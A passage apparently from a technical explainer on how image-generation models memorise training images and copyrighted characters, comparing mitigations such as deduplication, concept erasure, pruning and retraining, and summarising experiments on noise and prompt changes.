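| Deduplication | The training data, before training | Images whose repeats it missed, and some others | Little, because the pictures differ |
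| Varied captions | The training data and new captions | Some memorised images | Untested |
| Concept erasure | A list of names, the weights and further training | Most individual images, and possibly traces of the concept | Designed for this kind of subject |
| Pruning | A list of memorised prompts and the weights | Most of the images, though the usual prompts no longer produce them | Probably little |
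| Retraining the whole model | A list of memorised images, the weights and further training | A few listed images and any unlisted ones | Probably little |

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can handle memorised photographs well by detecting memorisation and changing the prompt, with a copy detector as backup for the works it knows about. A developer who publishes the weights needs to deduplicate the data before training and retrain the model afterwards, because users can remove any other safeguard. Retraining works only on memorised images that someone has already found.

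Characters are a different problem because a model that has learned one from thousands of pictures can draw it in many poses. The starting noise still affects the result, and the text does not have to force every attempt towards one image, so the noise difference may look quite normal.

Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They kept the prompts for ten cartoon characters unchanged and searched for starting noise that made the pictures less infringing. The average infringement score fell from 0.81 to 0.67, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. Rewriting the prompts instead lowered the score to 0.45, and doing both lowered it to 0.35. The researchers did not try changing the noise for memorised photographs, because that still gives the same picture.

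Concept erasure is the only method of changing the model that targets a subject rather than a particular picture. Developers have to decide separately whether to erase each character, and users may still be able to generate an erased character by describing it. A developer who erased the name "Tootle" would still have to check that a request for a purple fox with a trumpet no longer produced him, and that the model could still draw foxes.
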